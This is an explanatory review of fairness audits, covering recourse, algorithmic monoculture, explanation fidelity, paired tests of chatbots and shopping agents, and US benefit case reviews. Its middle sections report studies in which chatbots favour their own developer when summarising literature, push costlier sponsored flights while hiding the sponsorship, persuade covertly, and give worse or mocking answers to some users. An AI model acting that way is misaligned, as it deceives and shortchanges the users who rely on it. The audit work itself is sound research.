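Recourse is a change a person can make that would alter the model's decision about them. Much of the software in this area suggests such changes. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) instead look for people who have no recourse.

Their method starts with rules about what can change. Age only goes up, the number of bank accounts must be a whole number, and two more years of account history make the applicant two years older. From these rules a program lists every combination of features the person could reach, called the reachable set R(x), and asks the model about each one. Writing f = 0 for a refusal, the person has no recourse if

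f(x′) = 0 for every x′ in R(x).

One example uses 150 past borrowers and a model that considers two facts, whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. The most accurate model refuses exactly the 42 people for whom both are true, 15 of whom had repaid. Because neither fact can change from yes to no, nothing these 42 people do will get them a loan.

Kothari and colleagues then tested three common types of model on three consumer-credit datasets. The table gives the share of refused people who had no recourse.

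| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The spread within each row suggests that a dead end often depends on the choice of model as well as the applicant's circumstances. On the FICO data, XGBoost and the random forest performed almost equally well, so a lender could have spared some applicants a dead end with almost no loss in performance.

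The percentages are probably too low, because the rules covered only limits that apply to everybody. Someone who could in theory double her income counts as having recourse, even if caring for a sick parent keeps her from doing so. The method also needs features with a limited number of values, so the researchers sorted continuous ones into bands. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag harmful models, but not to certify safe ones.

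A decision that people can do nothing to change may or may not be a procedural harm, depending on the standard applied. Kothari and colleagues think that decisions about loans and jobs should respond to what people do, but that a content filter should not if that would let spammers game it. Impossible advice is a clearer failure, because a lender that copied it into its letters would be telling people to do things they cannot do. DiCE, a popular tool for suggesting changes, gave impossible suggestions to 42.1% of the people whom an XGBoost model refused on the FICO data.

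### The same people refused everywhere

Being unable to get a loan from one lender matters less if another lender would approve it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, decisions can be worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each decision-maker alone.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, supplied a measure of the effect on individuals, which they call outcome homogenization. If k decision-makers refuse shares p₁, …, pₖ of the same applicants,

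homogenization = (share refused by all k) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ).

The denominator is the share that all k would refuse if they decided independently. Suppose two employers each refuse half of their applicants. If they decided independently, 25% of applicants would get two refusals. If both employers use the same model, 50% get two refusals, and the measure is 50/25 = 2.

In their experiments, which counted errors instead of refusals, models trained on the same data usually failed the same people more often. Building on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects. In the image tests, the models trained from scratch overlapped most in whom they failed, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The overlap was generally greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race could miss it.

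*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Its models advised against 41.8% of applications, and employers rarely looked further at those. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were refused for all four, compared with about 3% if the decisions had been independent and made at the average rate. Among those who applied for ten, 4% were refused for all ten.

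None of the 939 applicants in a simulated sample would have been rejected by all 495 models the researchers could run. But an applicant would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms, where refusals looked independent. The contrast is weaker than it seems because the researchers in that study had tried to make the applications equally appealing, so no applicant was consistently weak. Real applicants differ, and employers deciding separately would still tend to refuse the same weak ones. Some of the excess at pymetrics may therefore be ordinary agreement about who is suitable.

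*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. That test needs an answer key. The paper's hiring simulation measures exclusion without one. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent rankings would leave out about 0.3%. But every firm had the same job description, so a good deal of agreement was to be expected.

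Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, get further in separating bias from agreement about merit. They had ten open models choose between pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. Each test applicant appeared in eight versions that differed only in name, which signalled race and sex, and graduation date, which signalled age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time.

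The exclusion rate was 5.6% before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, and 17.3% after it. Most of that rise came from the models agreeing more about things other than race, sex and age, probably qualifications, which an employer might well welcome. That agreement can't explain the differences between versions of the same applicant. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of the older versions and 14.5% of the younger ones. An older applicant who applied elsewhere would often have met the same bias again. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

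### Whether explanations are equally good

Many explanation tools build a simple stand-in that imitates the real model around one person's case. The stand-in's fidelity is the share of cases in which it reaches the same decision as the real model. An auditor can compare groups a and b with

fidelity gap = |fidelity(a) − fidelity(b)|.

If fidelity is 95% for one group and 85% for the other, the gap is ten percentage points, and the tool gets the second group's decisions wrong three times as often.

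Popoola and Sheppard propose a more general condition, that people who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same distribution of explanations whatever their group:

P(explanation | relevant features, group a) = P(explanation | relevant features, group b).

The model that penalised one loan applicant more heavily for debt fails this test if the explanations are accurate. But a tool that gave everyone the explanation "your score was too low" would pass, so equal explanations must also meet some minimum standard of accuracy and detail.

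A bigger problem is that the tools can be fooled. Popoola and Sheppard cite work in which researchers built discriminatory models whose discrimination did not show up in explanations from SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used methods. They conclude that no tool that explains a model from the outside, after the fact, can be used to certify that the model's decision process is fair. They also find that no existing metric measures whether different groups can understand their explanations and act on them equally well, which is what an applicant would care about most.

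Even a perfect explanation of a model's decision does not help an applicant if the lender's letter gives different reasons. Auditors also cannot learn from querying the model whether the lender sent notice, or whether anyone with the power to change the decision heard an appeal. They need the lender's records or tests of the live service to find out.

### Is an arbitrary decision unfair in itself?

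Cooper and colleagues think effectively arbitrary decisions are intuitively unfair. The best argument for this is the "crisis of justifiability" that Black, Raghavan and Barocas described in 2022, which *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses. A refused applicant can ask why the lender used this model and not an equally accurate one that would have approved her, and the lender can't answer that its model is more accurate. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026) cites research in which the people involved routinely saw such decisions as unfair. It also cites a finding that the usual remedy for group bias, forcing models to treat groups equally, can make decisions about individuals more arbitrary.

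Creel and Hellman disagree in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, arguing that arbitrariness is not a moral concern except in special circumstances. In the abstract of an earlier version (2021), they note that the human deciders whom algorithms replace also had arbitrary criteria, and they argue that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misclassifies. They are troubled when the same algorithm, or several built on the same data, shuts someone out of a broad range of opportunities for no good reason.

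The disagreement is partly about whether the applicant's complaint is comparative (others got better treatment) or non-comparative (she got less than she was owed). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both kinds without insisting that non-comparative complaints are really about fairness. A comparative complaint is hard to sustain here, because a fixed model gives identical applicants identical answers. To make a non-comparative complaint, she would have to say that the lender owed her a reason for refusing her in particular that would still hold if it switched to an equally good model, which few lenders have promised.

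Comparing a fixed model with a lottery also suggests that Creel and Hellman are broadly right. Drawing lots for the last interview slot among forty equally good candidates is arbitrary but fair, since everyone has the same chance. A fixed model gives an unlucky candidate no chance, and it will reject her again next month and at every other firm that uses it. The unfairness seems to come mostly from the repetition. But repeated rejection isn't always unfair, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2022. Someone who has not passed the bar exam can't complain that every law firm turns them down, and if there are more candidates than jobs, some people will miss out everywhere.

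The choice of model could have mattered for the 44% of people with ambiguous decisions in the COMPAS data, but they shouldn't be counted as harmed on that basis alone. Marx and colleagues suggest that such people should have a say in which model the operator uses and be able to contest its decisions, and that an operator might give them the benefit of the doubt. If a law or the operator's own policy guaranteed a human review in close cases, anyone in this group who didn't get one would have suffered a procedural harm. Without such a standard, an auditor can still use ambiguity to decide whose appeals to look at first.

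## Controlled tests for unequal service and hidden steering

In a paired test, an auditor sends a system two requests that differ in one feature and compares how it treats each. For example, a Spanish speaker who uses a city's benefits chatbot sees only her own answer, but an auditor can ask the same question in Spanish and English. The auditor needs only access to the service, not a copy of the model or the operator's records.

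US fair-housing groups were using this method long before chatbots, sending similar buyers of different races to the same estate agent and comparing the homes each one heard about. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2004 experiment in which researchers sent out fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

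### How to run a paired test

An auditor who suspects that a benefits chatbot refuses some people more often than others would go through six steps:

1. Choose one feature to vary, such as the user's name, dialect or stated schooling.
2. Write matched requests. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, advise keeping them identical word for word apart from that feature. If the feature is the wording itself, as with dialect, both versions must ask for the same thing.
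3. Send each version many times, because a chatbot can answer the same request differently from one moment to the next.
4. Have somebody score the answers without knowing which version produced them. Decide beforehand what to score, since anyone who tries enough measures will find a gap on one of them.
5. Compare the rates for the two versions and work out whether chance could explain the gap.
6. When making several comparisons, demand stronger evidence from each.

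Eloundou and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes suggested teaching projects and sometimes engineering ones, and the mix depended on the user's name. The difference between names disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". A test like this therefore needs many answers for each name to detect a difference, and several wordings of the question to show whether the difference extends beyond one wording.

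The randomness also determines how many requests the auditor needs. Suppose the chatbot refuses 5% of requests from one group and 6% from another. For refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the number of requests per group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning the test would show a gap 5% of the time if there were none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. Here n is 7.84 × 0.1039 / 0.0001, or about 8,150 requests per group.

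No single user could notice such a gap. In 100 requests she would expect six refusals instead of five, and she couldn't know that other users would expect five. Larger gaps take far fewer requests to detect. About 430 per group are enough to distinguish a 5% refusal rate from a 10% rate.

Making multiple comparisons raises the required sample size again. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance threshold and the system treats everybody alike, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which sets the threshold for each at 0.25%. The auditor would then need about 15,500 requests per group to detect the one-point gap.

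A well-run test shows that the feature being varied caused the difference in treatment, because nothing else differed systematically, but not whether the difference matters to real users or how often they encounter it. Measuring how often they encounter it requires usage logs.

### Worse answers for some users

Two studies from 2024 are still the usual starting points, although newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The biographies varied in schooling, fluency in English and country of origin. On the misconceptions questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all gave fewer correct answers to users with little education or weak English than when there was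 no biography.

Claude Opus also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% without a biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those sent to less educated users, such as a remark that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". GPT-4 rarely refused anyone. The wrong answers are outcome harms because the questions have an answer key, but only a comparison between users reveals that some people get more of them.

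Eloundou and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, found much less. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and had six OpenAI models answer them under different first names. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. They also had a language model look for pairs of answers that reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. To allow for chance, they subtracted the pairs that went the other way. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, but in more than 2% when the oldest model wrote stories. Human raters largely agreed with the language model about gender but agreed less about race, so the reassuring results on race deserve less confidence.

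The two studies don't really conflict. A first name reveals far less about a user than a biography does, and most requests to a chatbot give a stereotype little chance to affect the answer.

More recent tests suggest that the way people write still affects the service they get. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real users' requests for writing help into 190,911 versions of varying fluency and gave them to 34 open models. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests, though not their spelling mistakes. The least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. Users may welcome a matching style in casual conversation, but someone who asks for help with a cover letter probably wants it to read better than their request.

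*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and put them in other dialects. For Singaporean English and African American English, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on a set of yes/no questions and by 7 to 20 points on a broad test of knowledge. These figures probably overstate the effect, because a model that guessed right the first time might well guess wrong the second time even in the same dialect. A fairer comparison, which uses all the questions, also showed a drop in accuracy, but a smaller one.

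*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) identified 706 prompts that a model completed for some stated identities and refused for others. By itself, this list is weak evidence of unequal service, because a model that refused at random would also produce one like it. A better test is whether the model refuses some identities more often than others across the whole set of prompts.

### Neighbourhoods and salaries

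A recommendation can also vary with the user's identity without being obviously better or worse. The clearest case is housing, where US law forbids agents to steer buyers by race. In a 2024 audit by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 consistently pointed Black and white people towards neighbourhoods where their own race was the majority, especially in more segregated cities.

In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) extended that audit to seven models and to Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. They asked each model to recommend five zip codes to a home buyer who was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race. Some requests also gave preferences, such as budget, commute or family life. For every group and city, at least one model recommended zip codes with more residents of the buyer's own race even when race was the only information given. Adding preferences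 usually increased the number of models that did this.

In Chicago, when the buyer described a family's needs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent Black buyers to majority-Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored poorly on an index of income, employment and similar measures. They sent other buyers with the same stated needs mostly to the better-scoring North Side. In Houston, adding preferences removed or reversed the pattern for Black buyers.

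The Chicago result is better evidence than most of the correlations in the study. Samad and colleagues calculated each group's correlation separately, so a link between white buyers and white zip codes could arise even if a model sent buyers of every race to the same places. The audit also involved 252 comparisons (seven models, four cities, three kinds of prompt and three racial groups), and without a correction about 13 of those would look significant by chance at the 5% level. The models were already out of date when the paper appeared, and the researchers tested them without internet access, which a real housing search would use.

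Salary advice is easier to compare because the answer is a number. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used questions that already contained everything relevant to pay, such as the job, the city and the applicant's experience. GPT-5.2's recommended starting salary differed by about $1,200 a year depending on whether the model, when asked, identified the user as Black or white. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found that models recommended up to $5,000 more to older users who stated their age. The age gap may reflect an assumption that older people have more experience, which would be reasonable only if the question left experience out.

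### Are the invented users too artificial?

Few people begin a request for salary advice by stating their race. Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit that a language model wrote many of their biographies and that these may be caricatures that exaggerate the results. If so, paired tests could be measuring how chatbots respond to an unusual opening paragraph.

Weeber and colleagues tested this worry by giving seven models the same questions with six different signals of the user's age, gender or race. They checked 24 combinations of task and attribute for significant differences between groups. When the user stated the attribute in the message, 20 of the 24 combinations showed a difference. Only one did when the model got just a name in the operator's background instructions, and nine did when it got a real person's earlier conversations. So tests that use explicit statements probably do overstate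 the differences most users experience, perhaps because a model treats such statements as a request for a tailored answer.

Tonneau and colleagues found a more serious problem. Which group appears to get better treatment can depend on how the test signals a user's identity. They sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models, signalling race through names, dialect, past conversations or an explicit label. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals gave significantly opposite results about whether Black or white users did better. An auditor who relied on one signal would have contradicted the majority of signals 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender, and the majority may also be wrong.

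There are two good replies to the charge of artificiality. First, chatbots increasingly remember their users. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that a name or fact mentioned once can affect later answers without the user repeating it. A stored note that the user left school at 14 is similar to an invented biography. Second, real conversations still made a difference in nine of Weeber and colleagues' 24 combinations, although the researchers did not control the topics of those conversations, which may explain part of the difference.

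The most persuasive reply is that a person can get worse service without the system identifying her group. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models. One of them, OLMo 2, never identified users who wrote in African American English as Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two.

The objection therefore defeats broad claims such as "this chatbot gives Black users worse legal advice", at least when they rest on one signal, but not the narrower finding that altering one detail changed the answer to an otherwise identical question. If the detail is irrelevant, that finding shows that the system treated comparable requests differently. A user's sex can matter, for instance, because some symptoms call for different medical advice for men and women. Tonneau and colleagues sensibly recommend using several realistic signals and reporting the result for each separately.

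### What shopping agents choose

To test a shopping agent, an AI system that picks and buys products on a person's behalf, an auditor can vary the shop instead of the customer. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomized the products' positions and badges and slightly altered prices, ratings and review counts. Then they told each agent to choose something suitable for a typical person, and repeated this about 500 times for each of eight kinds of product.

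From the choices they estimated a score U for each product, which adds up the effects of its position, badges, price, ratings and reviews. The probability that an agent chooses product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ).

An "Overall Pick" badge, for instance, added 1.06 to a product's score with Claude Sonnet 4. That multiplies the odds of choosing the product by e^1.06, or about 2.9, which raises a 10% chance to 24%. The table gives the effects for a product that each agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. It also gives the price increase that moving the product from the bottom row to the top row would offset.

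| Agent | With a "Sponsored" tag | With an "Overall Pick" badge | Price rise offset by the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | roughly 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | roughly 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | about 17% |

A product's position can't be evidence of its quality, as a badge might be, because the researchers assigned positions at random. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was near the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

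Some of the agents' mistakes were outcome harms. When listings were identical except for small price differences, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest about 9% of the time. But when products differ in several ways, nobody can say that a customer got the wrong stapler. The agent still chose it partly because of its position on a page the customer never saw. This is steering even if nobody planned it, and a store that knew about the bias could charge sellers for placement in the top row.

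These results can go out of date with a single model update. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. But the general problem of position bias has outlasted these models. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures marketing cues by the price premium they can offset, still reports that agents strongly favour the options they see first.

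### Chatbots that favour their makers

A chatbot can also steer people through its choice of facts. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) posed as a research engineer with an interesting job at one AI company and an offer of better-paid but duller work at another. They asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with short summaries, and then swapped the companies' names.

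Claude models made the literature look more favourable to leaving a job when an engineer had an offer from Anthropic, their developer, than when the engineer already worked there. When Anthropic was making the offer, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers mentioned a paper arguing that people can make a dull job more meaningful, compared with 15% when Anthropic was the current employer. The model also summarised the paper in terms more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's were slightly biased against Google.

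The engineer would find it very hard to spot the steering from one answer, because the paper is real and relevant, and leaving it out would also be fine. The engineer could detect it only by repeating the question many times with the companies reversed.

Most of the models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of answers. Claude Fable 5 was the exception, mentioning a possible conflict of interest in 54.6% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic. That disclosure is useful, but the engineer can't tell from it which way the reading list is biased.

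Betley and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't rank the companies fairly, because they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude. In another of their tasks, the user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all the world's giraffes, that would decide whether money went to a good or a bad cause. Claude's estimates tended to favour the good cause, but adding the standard instructions from Anthropic's consumer site often greatly reduced the bias. Researchers usually test models through a programming interface without such instructions. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) similarly criticises research on product recommendations, most of which uses questions written by researchers and doesn't test the apps that consumers use.

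### Sponsored recommendations and who notices them

Advertising gives operators a direct reason to steer users. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and suggested, but did not require, that they favour sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users whose requests suggested high social status and 48.6% of those whose requests suggested low status. Many models also did not disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, although Claude recommended the more expensive flight much less often than most.

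Concealing a flight's sponsorship is a procedural harm even if an equivalent flight costs the same. If the sponsored flight costs more, a customer who buys it also suffers an outcome harm by overpaying.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) closely reproduced the main result with ten open models, then looked for prompts users could write to avoid the effect. The most effective short prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations to about 1/47 of its original level on the open models and to zero on two OpenAI models. This defence takes little effort, but people will use it only if they suspect they need it.

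The experiments also differ from the advertising that chatbot users now see. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the first live systems as cautious, with clearly labelled ads kept separate from the chatbot's answer. The experiments show what models will do if an operator asks them to blend promotion into their answers, but they don't show that operators are doing so.

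Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether such promotion works on people and whether they notice it. They had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running one of five leading models. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

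| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of participants who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and only 14.6% of those who used the chatbot that hid its intent. Participants who noticed bias could usually name the right books.

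The labels had surprisingly little effect, and the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was small enough to be chance. Even the 35.1% is hard to interpret, because participants who had read the warning may not have considered openly labelled promotion to be bias. Strictly speaking, the labelled chatbot was not steering anyone, because it disclosed the promotion.

A study that looked only for bad results from this steering would have found none. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. However, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) rightly warns against treating a choice of product as a measure of how much somebody benefits from it.

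Salvi and colleagues then told participants which books had been sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. The books had not changed. Some people may have concluded that a promoted book was likely to be worse, but others may have minded how they came to choose it.

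## Case reviews that score the process separately from the result

Paired tests use invented people, so finding out how a system treated real people requires reviewing their case files. Public bodies in the United States and England have reviewed case files for decades, and some score the process separately from the result. Their figures cover decisions that caseworkers made with the help of ordinary software and don't single out any AI system, so they are precedents for counting procedural harms rather than measurements of AI.

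### A correct refusal can still be an error

The closest precedent comes from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food. States run the program under federal rules and regularly review the files of a sample of households whose applications they refused or whose benefits they stopped. The federal regulation, eCFR's *Review of negative cases*, requires reviewers to report procedural problems "regardless of the validity of the decision". The share of cases with at least one error is the Case and Procedural Error Rate (CAPER).

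Reviewers fill in a standard form, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Negative Case Action Review Schedule* (2021). A case is valid only if the state was right to act, had the right reason, and gave the household that reason in a clear, correct and complete notice. The form has separate entries for the reason in the state's records, whether the file supports it, the reason in the notice, and whether the two reasons match. One code covers a notice whose reason is accurate but differs from the recorded one. That code would fit many of the invented lender's 10,000 letters, since an applicant's employment history may really be short even though the system marked her down for debt.

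The *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Quality Control Review Handbook* (2024) gives examples of how strict the test is. In one, a household applies on June 2 and never sends the proof of income the state requested. The 30-day limit runs out on the Saturday of a holiday weekend, so the state should wait until Tuesday, July 5, before refusing. The case is invalid because the state refuses on Friday, July 1, even though the household had still sent nothing by the Saturday.

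Missing records also count against the state. If the file doesn't contain enough to support the decision, the reviewer may phone the household for the missing information. If the decision is still unsupported, the case is invalid. A state that disagrees with a federal finding has 20 days to take it to an arbitrator.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) table gives a national rate of 43.81% for fiscal 2024. Rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. USDA's (2026) June announcement of fiscal 2025 results gave only the payment error rate, which is a different measure.

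Despite the wide spread in failure rates, Georgia's caseworkers probably weren't nearly twelve times as careless as South Dakota's. If a state's standard letter is unclear, every case that uses it can fail the review, and rewriting the letter could fix the problem in all of them.

### What the rate mixes together

SNAP's Case and Procedural Error Rate (CAPER) counts a case once, whether the state wrongly denied benefits to an eligible family or sent a correct letter late. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the fiscal 2023 rate of 44.5%. One case can appear in several rows of the breakdown.

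| Fault | Share of cases or notices |
|---|---|
| Decision inaccurate | 17% |
| Decision impossible to check from the file | 2% |
| Notice inaccurate | 18% |
| Notice not specific, clear or understandable | 15% |
| Notice without required language | 4% |
| Notice never sent | 7% |
| Notice late | 4% |
| Decision late | 13% |
| Decision too early | 3% |

The first two rows cover at most 19% of cases. That leaves at least 25.5% in which the file supported the decision but the state got something else wrong. Reviewers who looked only for wrong decisions would have passed all of those cases.

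Reviewers check whether the file supports the state's reason for acting, so even the 17% doesn't measure how many eligible families were refused. A household that the state refused for missing an interview it actually attended might have been over the income limit anyway.

New Mexico's review for fiscal 2025 gives more detail. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026) covers 811 cases, of which 139, or 17.14%, were invalid. The state's goal was 1%. Notices were the largest category, with 31 errors:

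- The state sent 15 notices to the wrong address.
- Nine were hard to understand.
- Three gave a reason that didn't match the reason for the action.
- Two never went out.
- One was incomplete, and in one the state misapplied policy in some other way.

Of the 31, 24 concerned households that were already receiving benefits and lost them.

The next largest category was application handling, with 25 errors, 14 of them late refusals. Mistakes about the type of action, wages and residency followed. The categories add up to 139, the number of invalid cases, so each case seems to appear under only one heading. A case with both a miscalculated income and an unreadable letter would be listed once, so 31 is best read as a minimum count of faulty notices.

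The 17.14% is New Mexico's own finding. Federal reviewers recheck some of the cases and adjust the rate, and they had not issued the adjusted figure when the state published its report in February 2026. Comparing the 17.14% with the state's official rate of 53.56% for fiscal 2024 therefore does not establish that the state cut its errors by two-thirds.

New Mexico's payment error rate for the same year, 16.62%, is close to this rate only by coincidence, because the two cover different populations and use different units. The payment error rate covers households that received benefits, and measures the dollars the state overpaid or underpaid as a share of the dollars it paid. Counted by case, 224 of the 1,016 payment files had an error, or 22%.

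Far more money also depends on the payment rate. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, and a recent federal law will require states at or above 6% to cover between 5% and 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. A state could respond by demanding more paperwork. Some eligible families would then fail to supply it, and because they would receive nothing, they would not be counted in the payment rate.

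### Failures that a rule-based review would pass

Those families might not appear in CAPER either. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* describes research by Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East on about a decade of one state's records. The state refused 35% of new applications and 32% of renewals for procedural reasons, meaning that the family didn't complete the process. The overall refusal rate was 65% when work requirements were in force and 60% when they were not, and procedural refusals explained the whole difference.

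Each of those refusals is valid under CAPER if the state asked for the right documents, waited the full time and sent a clear notice. The review measures whether a state followed its rules, so a badly designed rule can exclude many people without producing an error.

The handbook also excludes some cases from review. If a household's benefits run out at the end of the approved period and it hasn't applied to renew them, nobody reviews the closure. With federal approval, a state can also exclude households that lost benefits through a computer malfunction rather than a deliberate decision. That exclusion may be sensible for a review of caseworkers, but in a review of an AI system it could remove the cases the reviewer is looking for.

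### Marks for hearing both sides

The US Department of Labor uses a finer scale to review unemployment benefit decisions on questions such as why a claimant left a job. In an older edition of its scoring instructions, *The Data Collection Elements*, an official earns 10 points for obtaining all the important information from the claimant, 5 for some of it and 0 for none. Reviewers score the information from the employer separately.

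Officials can also earn the 10 points by documenting a reasonable attempt to get the information. Reaching the claimant by phone is enough, but an unanswered call counts only if the official follows up in writing. In a dismissal case, the claimant must have a chance to confirm or deny the employer's account if she could lose the benefit because of it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *ETA 9056 Nonmonetary Determination Quality Review* (2000) has further items for the opportunity to rebut, the application of the law, the written decision and the information about appeals.

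This design has a clear advantage over CAPER because it covers approvals as well as refusals. An official who awards benefits without asking the employer anything loses points even if the award was right. It also distinguishes an incomplete interview from no interview. But the points are a convention, and adding them up can hide a serious failure, because points for a thorough interview can offset those lost for a letter that leaves out how to appeal.

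The samples are fairly small. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefits Timeliness and Quality (BTQ) Review System*, a state that makes fewer than 100,000 of these decisions a year reviews 240 about how claimants left their jobs and 240 about other issues. Larger states review 400 of each. Two reviewers must independently examine a case before failing it because the official decided the wrong question, and a third joins if they disagree.

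### When nobody can say what would have happened

Both American reviews leave open what the fault did to the person. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about councils and care providers, must determine this before recommending a remedy. Its *Guidance on remedies* (2025) separates fault, meaning what the organisation did wrong, from injustice, meaning what the fault did to somebody. The guidance states, "We do not remedy the fault". Injustice includes a lost opportunity, and the ombudsman decides on the balance of probabilities whether the fault caused it.

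Often the evidence can't show whether a procedural fault changed the result. Suppose a council never assesses a disabled man's care needs. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman says it is then not usually possible to determine, even on the balance of probabilities, what care he should have received. Unlike a court applying the no-difference test, the ombudsman can treat the man's uncertainty as an injustice in itself.

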